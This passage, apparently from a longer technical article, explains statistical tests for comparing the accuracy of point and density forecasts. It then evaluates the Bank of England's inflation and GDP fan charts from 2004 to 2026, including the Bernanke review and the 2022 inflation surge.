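These figures leave out parameter estimation, which the test handles with its block bootstrap. Corradi and Swanson discuss subsampling as an alternative for tests of many models. The researcher computes the statistic on every run of, say, 30 consecutive forecasts and takes the critical value from the distribution of those results. Subsampling needs no correction for estimation error and, unlike the bootstrap, gives the right size even when some competitors are clearly poor.

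Subsampling reduces the test's power because, if a competitor is truly better, its lead also raises the statistics on the short runs, and so the critical value. With 300 forecasts and runs of 30, the lead raises the full statistic in proportion to √300 = 17.3 and the critical value in proportion to √30 = 5.5, so the rise in the critical value offsets about a third of the rise in the statistic. Under the bootstrap, the critical value doesn't grow with the lead.

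### Forecasts that nearly coincide

Mitchell and Hall's experiment includes the case a = b = 0, in which both forecasters always issue N(0, 1). The score difference is zero in every period, so its variance is also zero, and the reported rejection rate is 0.000. Published forecasts are rarely identical, but forecasts from nested models, where one model contains the other, can be nearly identical.

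Suppose forecaster 1 always issues N(0, 1), while forecaster 2 estimates b from R observations and issues N(b̂x₂, 1). If the true b is zero, the two forecasts differ only by estimation noise. Forecast 2 scores b̂²/2 lower on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is about |b̂|. If forecaster 2 keeps the same estimate for P forecasts, the statistic is centred at √P × |b̂|/2 in favour of forecaster 1's smaller model. Since b̂ is typically about 1/√R, this shift depends on P/R and doesn't disappear in large samples. With P = R, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects in about 8% of samples, mostly in favour of the smaller model. A one-sided test for whether the larger model is better rejects in only about 2.5%. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the correct distribution for nested models.

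For point forecasts, Corradi and Swanson proposed a test that avoids the vanishing variance by checking whether any omitted variable, or any nonlinear function of one, helps to predict the benchmark's errors. In the example, it checks whether the average of (error of forecast 1) × x₂ is zero. This product has expected value b and variance 1 + 2b², which doesn't vanish when b = 0. With b = 0.4, a test of x₂ alone needs 65 forecasts for 80% power instead of 212. Rejection shows that x₂ matters, but not that a forecast with an estimated coefficient on x₂ will be more accurate.

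### A null hypothesis about methods

Those two questions have different answers when the coefficient is small. If forecaster 2 estimates b from R observations, her expected lead is about

½(b² − 1/R).

Here b² is the gain from using x₂, and 1/R is the loss from having to estimate its coefficient. With R = 100, including x₂ improves the forecasts only if b is above 0.1. If b is 0.05, x₂ affects the outcome, but leaving it out still gives better forecasts.

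The Diebold-Mariano test, as West and White developed it, compares models at their pseudo-true parameters, so its null here is b = 0. Giacomini and White's (2006) test compares the forecasts as issued, and its null is b² = 1/R. Corradi and Swanson (2012), in *A Survey of Recent Advances in Forecast Accuracy Comparison Testing*, point out that estimates from a long window are close to the pseudo-true parameters, which is why Giacomini and White recommend a fairly short window of fixed length. With such a window, the variance of the score difference stays positive, and the normal distribution remains valid for nested models.

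The method must include regular re-estimation. Suppose that b² = 1/R, so that the two methods are equally good on average, and that forecaster 2 estimates b only once. Her expected lead from then on is ½[b² − (b̂ − b)²], which is zero on average over all the samples she might have drawn but almost never zero in her own sample. Given enough forecasts, the test will therefore reject the null hypothesis in one direction or the other, even though it is true. A rolling window replaces each estimate in time, so the good and bad draws average out. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2019), McCracken recommends against estimating only once (the fixed scheme) for these tests, based on his simulations. He also found that the variance estimate sometimes needs a very large number of lags.

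### Long horizons and short samples

The most common fault in practice is a poor estimate of the variance of d̄. For the most recent evidence, Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated 5,000 samples for each of several hundred settings. One forecast is always zero, and the other is the average of the latest 25 to 175 outcomes. They chose the true mean so that the two forecasts have the same expected squared error, the balance between bias and estimation noise that makes b² equal to 1/R above.

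Shin and Schor used point forecasts and squared error, but their results hold exactly for log scores of normal densities with the same constant variance. The log score difference is then the squared-error difference multiplied by a constant, which cancels in the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

Consecutive rolling averages share nearly all their observations, so the loss differences are autocorrelated for as many periods as the window is long, even at a one-step horizon. The table gives the share of samples of 75 forecasts in which a test at the 5% level rejected the true null hypothesis. In the last three rows, the weights on the covariances decline to zero at lag M.

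| Variance estimate and critical value | 1 step ahead | 3 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariances up to lag h − 1, normal | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Same, with small-sample correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Declining weights, M = 4, normal | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Declining weights, M = 12, normal | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Declining weights, M = 12, adjusted | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

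The small-sample correction is one that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P]

and takes critical values from a Student t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. For 40 forecasts at a five-quarter horizon the factor is 0.89, so a statistic of 2.10 becomes 1.86. The table shows that this helps but isn't enough at long horizons.

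Simply adding lags doesn't help either. A variance estimate with M = 12 captures more of the autocorrelation, but with 75 observations it is itself very noisy, and the normal critical value of 1.96 takes no account of that. The adjusted critical value does. Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang derived it under the assumption that M stays a fixed fraction c of the sample, and approximated it as

1.96 + 2.97c + 0.42c² − 0.53c³.

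Shin and Schor set M to 1.3√P, rounded up, as other researchers had recommended. The critical value is 2.44 with 75 forecasts, where c is 0.16, and 2.64 with 40 forecasts.

The better size comes with little loss of power. Shin and Schor compared the tests after adjusting each one's critical value to make it reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. For one-step forecasts with a false null hypothesis, the version with M = 12 rejected in 12.7% of samples of 75, compared with 8.6% for the original test. In samples of 1,000, the figures were 80.6% and 75.1%. The adjustment was imperfect in a second design, with autocorrelation only up to lag h − 1, where a true null hypothesis was still rejected in about 7% of samples of 1,000 at short horizons.

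Their example from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters shows how much this can matter. From 2007 to 2016 the survey's forecasts of current-quarter output growth had smaller squared errors than a no-change forecast. The original test gives a statistic of 2.79 over these 40 quarters, which is clearly significant. With M = 9 the statistic is 2.26, below the adjusted critical value of 2.64. Shin and Schor tried a range of values for M, always with adjusted critical values, and the test rejected only for M = 1, 2 and 3. But for the survey's year-ahead unemployment forecasts from 1987 to 1996, it rejected for every value they tried. Reporting the result for a range of lags, as they suggest, is easy and would have shown that the first finding depends on the choice of M.

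### When the better forecast changes

All these tests compare the average performance of forecasts. A model that forecasts better in calm years and worse in turbulent ones can have an average lead of zero, and the Diebold-Mariano test will then treat the two forecasts as equally good. Even a clear average lead can come from one episode rather than a lasting difference, as with NIESR's four poor forecasts from 1993.

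Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi addressed this in 2010 with their fluctuation test. The researcher computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window of m forecasts, dividing by the same full-sample standard error estimate each time, and takes the largest absolute value. Because this is the largest of many statistics, its 5% critical value is higher than 1.96. It is about 2.8 when the window covers half the sample, and it rises as the window gets shorter.

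For example, suppose 200 independent score differences have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second. The full-sample average is close to zero, but over either half the statistic is about 4.5 in absolute value, well beyond the critical value of 2.8. A HAC variance estimate treats the change in mean as autocorrelation, which lowers the statistic to about 3.3 with four lags. The test still rejects here, but in a shorter sample it might not. A plot of the moving statistic also shows when the better forecast changed, which a single average can't.

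The conditional version of Giacomini and White's test asks whether the next winner is predictable. The null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero given what the researcher knew beforehand:

E[dₜ | information at t − 1] = 0.

If that holds, dₜ is uncorrelated with anything known at t − 1. The researcher picks a few test variables and checks this. Mitchell and Hall suggest a constant and the previous score difference, h = (1, dₜ₋₁). Let Z̄ be the average of the products (dₜ, dₜ₋₁dₜ) over P periods and Σ̂ their estimated covariance matrix. The statistic is

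GW = P × Z̄′ Σ̂⁻¹ Z̄,

which in large samples has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis, so the 5% critical value is 5.99. If the two products are uncorrelated, GW is just the sum of two squared t-statistics, one for the average lead and one for its persistence. For one-step forecasts the null hypothesis rules out autocorrelation in the products, and the ordinary sample covariance is enough. Forecasts several steps ahead overlap and still need a HAC estimate.

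Suppose the score difference dₜ averages zero but has an autocorrelation of 0.3, so that whichever forecast is ahead tends to stay ahead for a while. With 100 periods, the GW statistic averages around 10, although there is no average difference for the Diebold-Mariano test to detect. The researcher can then regress dₜ on the test variables and use the forecast predicted to score better in the next period. A recession indicator would be a natural test variable for models that do well only in booms.

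The extra variable reduces power when the lead is constant. A test with two degrees of freedom needs 23% more data than a test with one for the same power, so the required number of forecasts for a = 0 and b = 0.4 rises from 212 to about 260.

### Does holding out data waste it?

In 2015, twenty years after the original article, Diebold objected to many uses of the test. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, but most applications use it to compare models. He argued that a researcher who has the models and the full data set should compare the models on all of the data with standard tests or information criteria, because setting aside part of the sample for forecasting discards information and lowers power.

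In the example, suppose a = 0, b = 0.4 and the researcher has 100 observations. An ordinary t-test of whether b is zero, using all 100, has an average t-statistic of 4 and detects the effect 98% of the time. Comparing the scores of the two forecasts on the last 50 observations detects it 28% of the time, even if the researcher already knows b. Scoring all 100 observations would raise this only to about 49%. So the smaller sample explains part of the loss of power, but more of it arises because the t-test tests whether x₂ has any effect, while the score comparison measures which of two given densities is closer to the truth.

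Diebold's argument is strong when the choice is between two stable, fully specified models. Vuong's test uses all the data and works even if both models are wrong. But full-sample tests require the researcher to have the models. Corradi and Swanson point out that forecasts from professional forecasters often come without the models behind them, and the UK fan charts also included a committee's judgement. Such forecasts are already out of sample, so no data need to be held out.

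Holding out data can also help when the researcher has searched through many specifications, since a good fit on the data used for the search means little. This protection is partial, because the researcher can still change the model after seeing the out-of-sample results. And if relationships change over time, a model that fits the whole sample best may still forecast poorly. Diebold accepts that out-of-sample comparisons are useful for studying how models performed in particular historical episodes.

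### Testing again every quarter

A central bank that compares its forecasts with a rival's will want to repeat the test as each new outcome arrives, but the usual critical value is valid for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 that repeating a 5% test as data accumulate, and stopping at the first rejection, raises the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. That chance is 14% with five equally spaced tests and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

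Sequential tests solve this by using a quantity whose whole path is under control. Imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and stakes part of it each period on forecast 2 being better. Let gₜ be forecast 2's lead under a bounded loss, such as Corradi and Swanson's, which keeps gₜ between −1 and 1. The capital evolves as

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜgₜ),

where the bettor chooses the stake λₜ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the outcome. If forecast 2 is never better in expectation, the bet is never favourable and the expected capital can't grow. An inequality due to Jean Ville then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. The researcher can look at it every quarter, stop whenever it passes 20 and reject at the 5% level.

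Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel built tests of this kind for probability forecasts, as did Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. These tests do not need much more data than a one-off test. With a = 0 and b = 0.4, a bettor who knew the best constant stake would need about 170 forecasts on average, which is about what a one-sided test on the CRPS needs for 80% power. A real bettor has to learn the stake along the way and will take longer.

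Log scores are unbounded, so they don't fit this scheme directly, but they have a separate sequential test with a stricter null hypothesis, that forecast 1 is the true density. Under that hypothesis, the ratio f₂(y)/f₁(y) has an expected value of 1, and the running product of these ratios behaves like the bettor's capital. The product reaches 20 when forecast 2's total lead in log score reaches ln 20, or 3.0 log points. In the example, with a lead of 0.08 per quarter, that takes about 40 quarters on average, compared with 212 forecasts for the test of equal accuracy. However, a lead of 3.0 is evidence only that forecast 1 is not the true density, not that forecast 2 will keep scoring better. The guarantee also holds only for one-step forecasts, because the ratios for overlapping horizons depend on one another, so a year-ahead fan chart would need a further adjustment.

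## UK fan charts since 2004

Mitchell and Hall's record of the Bank of England's fan charts ends in 2003, during a calm period. That December the government replaced the RPIX target of 2.5% with a target of 2% for the consumer prices index (CPI), and the inflation charts switched to the new index. The charts have since covered a financial crisis, a pandemic and the highest inflation in four decades. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended abolishing them. The Bank still publishes them but has changed how it produces them.

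### Quantiles and thresholds

Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted CRPS came up in the discussion of tails. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, pair it with a score that weights quantiles instead, and they use the Bank's inflation densities as a test case. Let q be the forecast's α-quantile, the value that the outcome should stay below with probability α. The quantile score is

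QSα = 2 (1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y).

Lower scores are better, and the average score over all α from 0 to 1 is the CRPS. The two forecasts of 2% inflation from the start, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, have 95% quantiles of 2.8% and 4.5%. If inflation is 2.2%, the narrow forecast scores 0.06 at that quantile and the wide one 0.23. If inflation is 3.1%, the narrow forecast scores 0.53 and the wide one 0.14.

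A researcher can weight the upper quantiles more heavily, and the score stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. For a central bank this is often more convenient than weighting thresholds, because the same inflation rate can be in the tail of the forecast in one year and near its centre in another. In 2005 inflation of 4% was a remote risk, while in November 2026 it was the Bank's central projection for the end of 2027. Weights on the upper quantiles emphasise the same part of the forecast distribution in both years. Plotting the average quantile score against α for two forecasts shows at which quantiles one does better than the other, and the area between the curves is the difference in CRPS.

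In *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, Galbraith and van Norden (2009) reduce each fan chart to the probability that inflation will exceed its target or that growth will exceed 2.5%. They then assess the calibration and resolution of these probabilities. Calibration means that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Resolution means that the event's frequency differs between high and low forecast probabilities.

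The squared error of a probability forecast splits into exactly these parts. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let p be the forecast probability, let r be the frequency of the event on occasions with that p, and let m be its overall frequency. Then

E[(x − p)²] = E[(p − r)²] − E[(r − m)²] + m(1 − m).

The three terms are the calibration error, the resolution and the unavoidable variance. Suppose inflation exceeds the target half the time. A forecaster who always says 50% has perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 70% on some occasions and 30% on the others, and whose probabilities match how often inflation exceeds the target, scores 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% and 10% on those same occasions has the same resolution but is overconfident, and scores 0.25, no better than the first.

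Galbraith and van Norden (2012) confirmed some of the limitations earlier studies had found. The growth charts had little or no ability to predict low growth beyond the current quarter, partly because statisticians revise GDP so much. *The GDP fan charts* (2008) had already found problems at short horizons, but its results at longer horizons depended on which GDP estimate counted as the outcome. That choice is hard to avoid when evaluating growth forecasts. The Bank intends its GDP fan to cover the mature estimate, after revisions, yet its forecasts look better against the first release.

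### Committee judgement against quantile regressions

A two-piece normal distribution has a long left tail only if the committee decides to put one there. Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel (2023), in *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan*, compared the committee's GDP charts with densities whose tails come from data. An ordinary regression predicts the mean. A quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile τ at horizon h from a set of predictors x:

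Q(τ) = α(τ) + β(τ)′x,

with separate coefficients for each quantile and each horizon, chosen to minimise the quantile score above. If tight credit lowers the 5th percentile of growth but leaves the median alone, the forecast acquires a longer left tail. In the 2023 draft, the regressions described the left tail of GDP growth better than the fan charts did.

A successor study, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), also covers inflation. They made forecasts for 2004 to early 2025, re-estimating the models each time on all earlier data. Their inflation model uses past inflation, inflation expectations, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, a measure of corporate borrowing costs and oil prices. Their GDP model uses recent activity, financial stress, global credit growth and the price of imported fuel. They fitted a skewed t distribution to the quantiles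 to get a density.

They compared the densities with Amisano and Giacomini's weighted likelihood ratio test. The table gives the test statistics. A positive number favours the fan chart, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

| Variable | Quarters ahead | Centre | Both tails | Left tail | Right tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0 | 2.92 | 2.47 | 3.68 | 2.91 |
| Inflation | 1 | 4.14 | 1.26 | 3.45 | 2.41 |
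| Inflation | 4 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 2.45 | 2.23 |
| Inflation | 8 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 2.81 | 1.51 |
| Inflation | 12 | 1.78 | −0.57 | 1.73 | −0.10 |
| GDP growth | 0 | −1.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −4.95 |
| GDP growth | 1 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GDP growth | 4 | 1.81 | −1.03 | −0.19 | 1.93 |
| GDP growth | 8 | −1.01 | −1.29 | −1.53 | −0.91 |
| GDP growth | 12 | 1.13 | −1.20 | −0.12 | 1.31 |

For inflation, the fan charts perform clearly better up to a year ahead, and by a smaller margin after that. Aikman and colleagues say this was almost to be expected. One likely reason is that the Bank takes the first two quarters of its inflation forecast from statistical models of detailed price components, which a regression on five predictors can't match.

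The GDP results give little support to their claim that quantile regressions do better in the tails. Only one of the 20 GDP statistics is significant, in the right tail for the current quarter, and none of the left-tail or both-tails statistics goes beyond −1.53. A single outlying quarter can't explain the significant result, because it would raise both the average and its standard error, and so couldn't push the statistic much beyond 1. A more likely source is a predictor built from monthly GDP, which covers the first two months of a quarter before the quarterly figure is published.

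As described earlier, the weighted test can also reward a forecast for exaggerating the region of interest, but the table offers a partial way round this. If the weights are Amisano and Giacomini's own, the left-tail weight 1 − Φ(y) and the right-tail weight Φ(y) add up to 1 in every period. The fan chart's average leads on the two weighted scores then add up to its lead on the plain log score, which is proper. So when both statistics are positive, the fan chart has the better plain log score. This is the case for inflation at every horizon up to two years. For GDP, the fan chart is ahead one quarter out and the regressions are ahead two years out, while at the other horizons the two statistics have opposite signs.

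The results for calibration are slightly different. A joint test of the PITs across horizons, in three versions that weight the horizons differently, rejects neither the fans nor the regressions for inflation. For GDP, it rejects the fans in two versions and the regressions in all three. The regressions are therefore hardly a trustworthy guide to the tails of GDP, even if they sometimes score well there.

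Aikman and colleagues searched over many regression specifications for the lowest CRPS, which probably helps the regressions. If that search used the same years as the comparison, the regressions had some benefit of hindsight. The inflation fan charts still outperform them, but the advantage matters more for the GDP results, where the margins are thin.

Bank staff have been developing similar tools for internal use. The Bank of England's *Beyond point estimates* (2025) describes a model that uses data of different frequencies to forecast the whole distribution of near-term GDP growth.

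### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

CPI inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecasts. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of the miss to the rise in energy prices after those forecasts, and most of the rest to other global factors.

Suppose the fan had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about twice that of the widest year-ahead fan among the 22 that Wallis examined. Its 90% band would then reach 2.5 points above the centre, and an outcome 8 points above the centre would lie 5.5 points outside the band. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an outcome at least that high is about one in 20 million.

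In 2005 the Bank of England checked its fan charts by calculating the share of outcomes that fell in each band. Under that method, inflation of 11.1% counts as one outcome outside the fan, the same as a narrow miss. The scores take the distance into account, but to very different degrees. Suppose two fans have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and that 1 is correct in calm quarters.

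| | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fan's average lead in a calm quarter | 0.128 | 0.028 |
| Wide fan's lead in a quarter with an 8-point miss | 17.4 | 0.28 |
| Calm quarters needed to offset the miss | 136 | 10 |

Under the log score, the wide fan's advantage in one such quarter outweighs the narrow fan's advantage over 34 years in which it was right. Under the CRPS, it outweighs two and a half years. Either weighting can be reasonable, depending on the user. A user who would be ruined by the surge should want the wide fan, while one who sets wages every spring may not care. But an average log score over 2004 to 2025 largely measures how well each forecast did in 2022, so a researcher who reports one should also report the average without the 2022 quarters.

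The surge also magnifies differences between forecasts that have the same width and slightly different centres. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1.5 and one centre is half a point higher. If the outcome equals one of the centres, the forecast with that centre leads by 0.06 in log score and 0.07 in CRPS. If inflation is 8 points above the lower centre, the higher forecast leads by 1.72 in log score and 0.5 in CRPS. The log score lead is then 31 times as large, and the CRPS lead less than eight times as large. The CRPS lead can't exceed half a point, the distance between the two centres, however far inflation goes.

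The Bank of England compared its central forecasts with those from an autoregression, a Bayesian vector autoregression, its main economic model run without judgement and a survey of outside forecasters, and found that none of them would have done better over the past decade. It argues that such comparisons control for volatility because every method faces the same shocks. But a large common shock doesn't cancel in squared errors. It multiplies any small difference between the forecasts, so the ranking may depend on which forecast happened to be half a point higher in 2021.

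Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, uses a wider set of loss functions, including some that penalise errors in one direction more than the other. She finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remain accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the recent errors. This agrees with the density results of Aikman and colleagues, and it makes the favourable verdict on these forecasts less dependent on squared error. All these comparisons are relative, though, so the Bank could do well in them even if every forecast was badly wrong.

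Another difficulty is that the Bank's charts give a 10% chance to outcomes outside the shaded area but don't show how that 10% is spread. Researchers usually extend the two-piece normal formula beyond the fan, which produces the large penalty for 2022. With a standard deviation of 1.5, an 8-point miss has a log score of −15.5. If the score uses only the published 5% probability of an outcome above the fan, the same miss scores ln 0.05 = −3.0.

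The censored likelihood score from the section on tails suits this case. The researcher censors both forecasts at the edges of the Bank's fan. If inflation is above the upper edge, the Bank scores ln 0.05 and a rival that had put 15% there scores ln 0.15, which is 1.1 higher. Both forecasts must be censored at the same edges. If each were censored at its own, a forecaster could gain by narrowing the fan, since no outcome outside it would score below −3.0. The drawback of censoring is that a forecast that allowed for inflation of 11% gets no more credit than one that allowed for 5%, provided they put the same total probability above the edge.

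Survey forecasts have the same limitation. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011), in *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, study the UK inflation densities in the Bank's Survey of External Forecasters, whose respondents assign probabilities to a few ranges. They favour the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ranges. If the highest range is open-ended, inflation of 11.1% gets the same score as inflation just above the range's lower bound.

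After 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low, which energy prices can't fully explain. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that slow reactions played a part. When one-step forecasts miss in the same direction several times in a row, by growing amounts, forecasters can estimate a new trend from the errors. A run of density forecasts that are too low produces PITs close to 1 in successive quarters.

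The inflation fans still passed Aikman and colleagues' calibration test, probably because there were only 85 quarters and the misses of 2021 to 2023 overlap so much that they count as little more than one episode in a test that allows for dependence. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the fans described the risk of 2022 well.

### Why Bernanke wanted to drop the charts

In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting. His report, published on 12 April 2024, made 12 recommendations, including eliminating the fan charts. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he wrote that they had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little attention from the public. He also thought they added little to what the Bank could say more directly. He wanted the Bank to make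 more use of scenarios instead, meaning worked-out alternative paths for the economy.

These reasons mostly concern communication. Bernanke did study the accuracy of the Bank's central forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, and found that it had worsened since the pandemic by about as much as that of other central banks and outside forecasters. His recommendation to drop the charts was not based on their having lost to a rival density forecast.

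The complaint about foundations is more relevant to accuracy. The width and skew of a chart combined past forecast errors with the committee's judgement, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. Aikman and colleagues, who include Bank staff, make this point when arguing for quantile regressions, which derive the tails from named predictors. A density with unclear origins can still score well, as the inflation fan charts did, but when it scores badly it is hard to tell what to fix.

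In its response to the review, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations and agreed that the fan charts had not worked as a way to tell the public about risks. It left open whether scenarios could replace the charts. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise the reactions of academics and market economists who follow the Bank. The main themes included retiring the fan chart and questions the review had not addressed, such as whether the Bank's staff should own the forecast.

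In the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2025), the central projection is a staff proposal that a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline. Previously, it was the committee's best collective judgement. The report still includes fan charts, with their width based on forecast errors since 2004, excluding those made during the pandemic. The committee now expresses its view of the risks through two scenarios, one with more persistent inflation and one with weaker demand, instead of through the skew of the fan charts.

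In April 2026, when the Iran war was making energy prices volatile, the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of a single forecast (Reuters, 2026). It had returned to a central projection by July. The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again presents its central projection with fan charts and two scenarios. The darkest band covers 30% of the probability and the whole fan covers 90%.

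### Testing what the Bank publishes now

Joining the old charts to the new ones puts two forecasting methods in one sample. Until 2025 the density included the committee's judgement of uncertainty and skew, and it now combines a central projection with a formula. The Giacomini-White test compares forecasting methods, so the record for the new method starts in November 2025, and the April 2026 report contained no single forecast to score. In the simulations, detecting a moderate difference required 212 forecasts, which would take until the 2070s to collect at one per quarter.

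The new formula uses a long window of past errors, the same choice that made NIESR's fans far too wide in the 1990s. Suppose the Bank's window holds 90 errors, of which 85 have a standard deviation of 1 point and five are misses of 5 points. The root mean squared error is then 1.53 points, so the five large misses widen later fans by about half. If inflation settles down, the fans will be too wide for years.

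The wide fan looks sensible so far. In November 2025 the Bank projected inflation of 2.5% for the end of 2026, and a year later it expected 3.8%. That 1.3-point revision is well inside a fan with a standard deviation of 1.5, but it would be outside the 90% band of a fan with a standard deviation of 0.6, which was typical before 2003. The projection for the end of 2027 rose from 2.1% to 4.0% between the July and November 2026 reports.

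Scenarios have no probabilities attached, so no scoring rule applies to them and they can't replace the fan chart in a test. The Bank chose its November 2025 scenarios for their relevance to policy, not their likelihood. After the event, any outcome between the scenario paths will seem to have been foreseen.

A density can at least show how much probability lies outside the range of the scenarios. The November 2026 report puts inflation at the end of 2027 at 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% in the scenario with higher energy prices and 3.6% in the one with weaker demand. If the fan around 4.0% has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, only 45% of its probability lies between 3.6% and 5.5%, and a further 39% lies below 3.6%. Aikman and colleagues suggest using their densities for this kind of comparison.

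The Bank's own evaluations now concentrate on central forecasts. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of accuracy, bias and efficiency used in them, none of which scores a density. The Bank has released the code with a dataset of about two million records, including the successive versions of the data.

The dataset would nevertheless support a useful density comparison before the 2070s, because the new recipe is mechanical and can be applied to the past. For each quarter since 2004, a researcher could take the central forecast the Bank published at the time, set the width from the errors known by then, and compare the resulting density's score with that of the chart the committee issued. Both densities would have the same centre, so the difference in scores would measure the value of the committee's judgement of width and skew. The skew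 made no detectable difference between 1993 and 2003, but no outcome in that decade tested the right tail.
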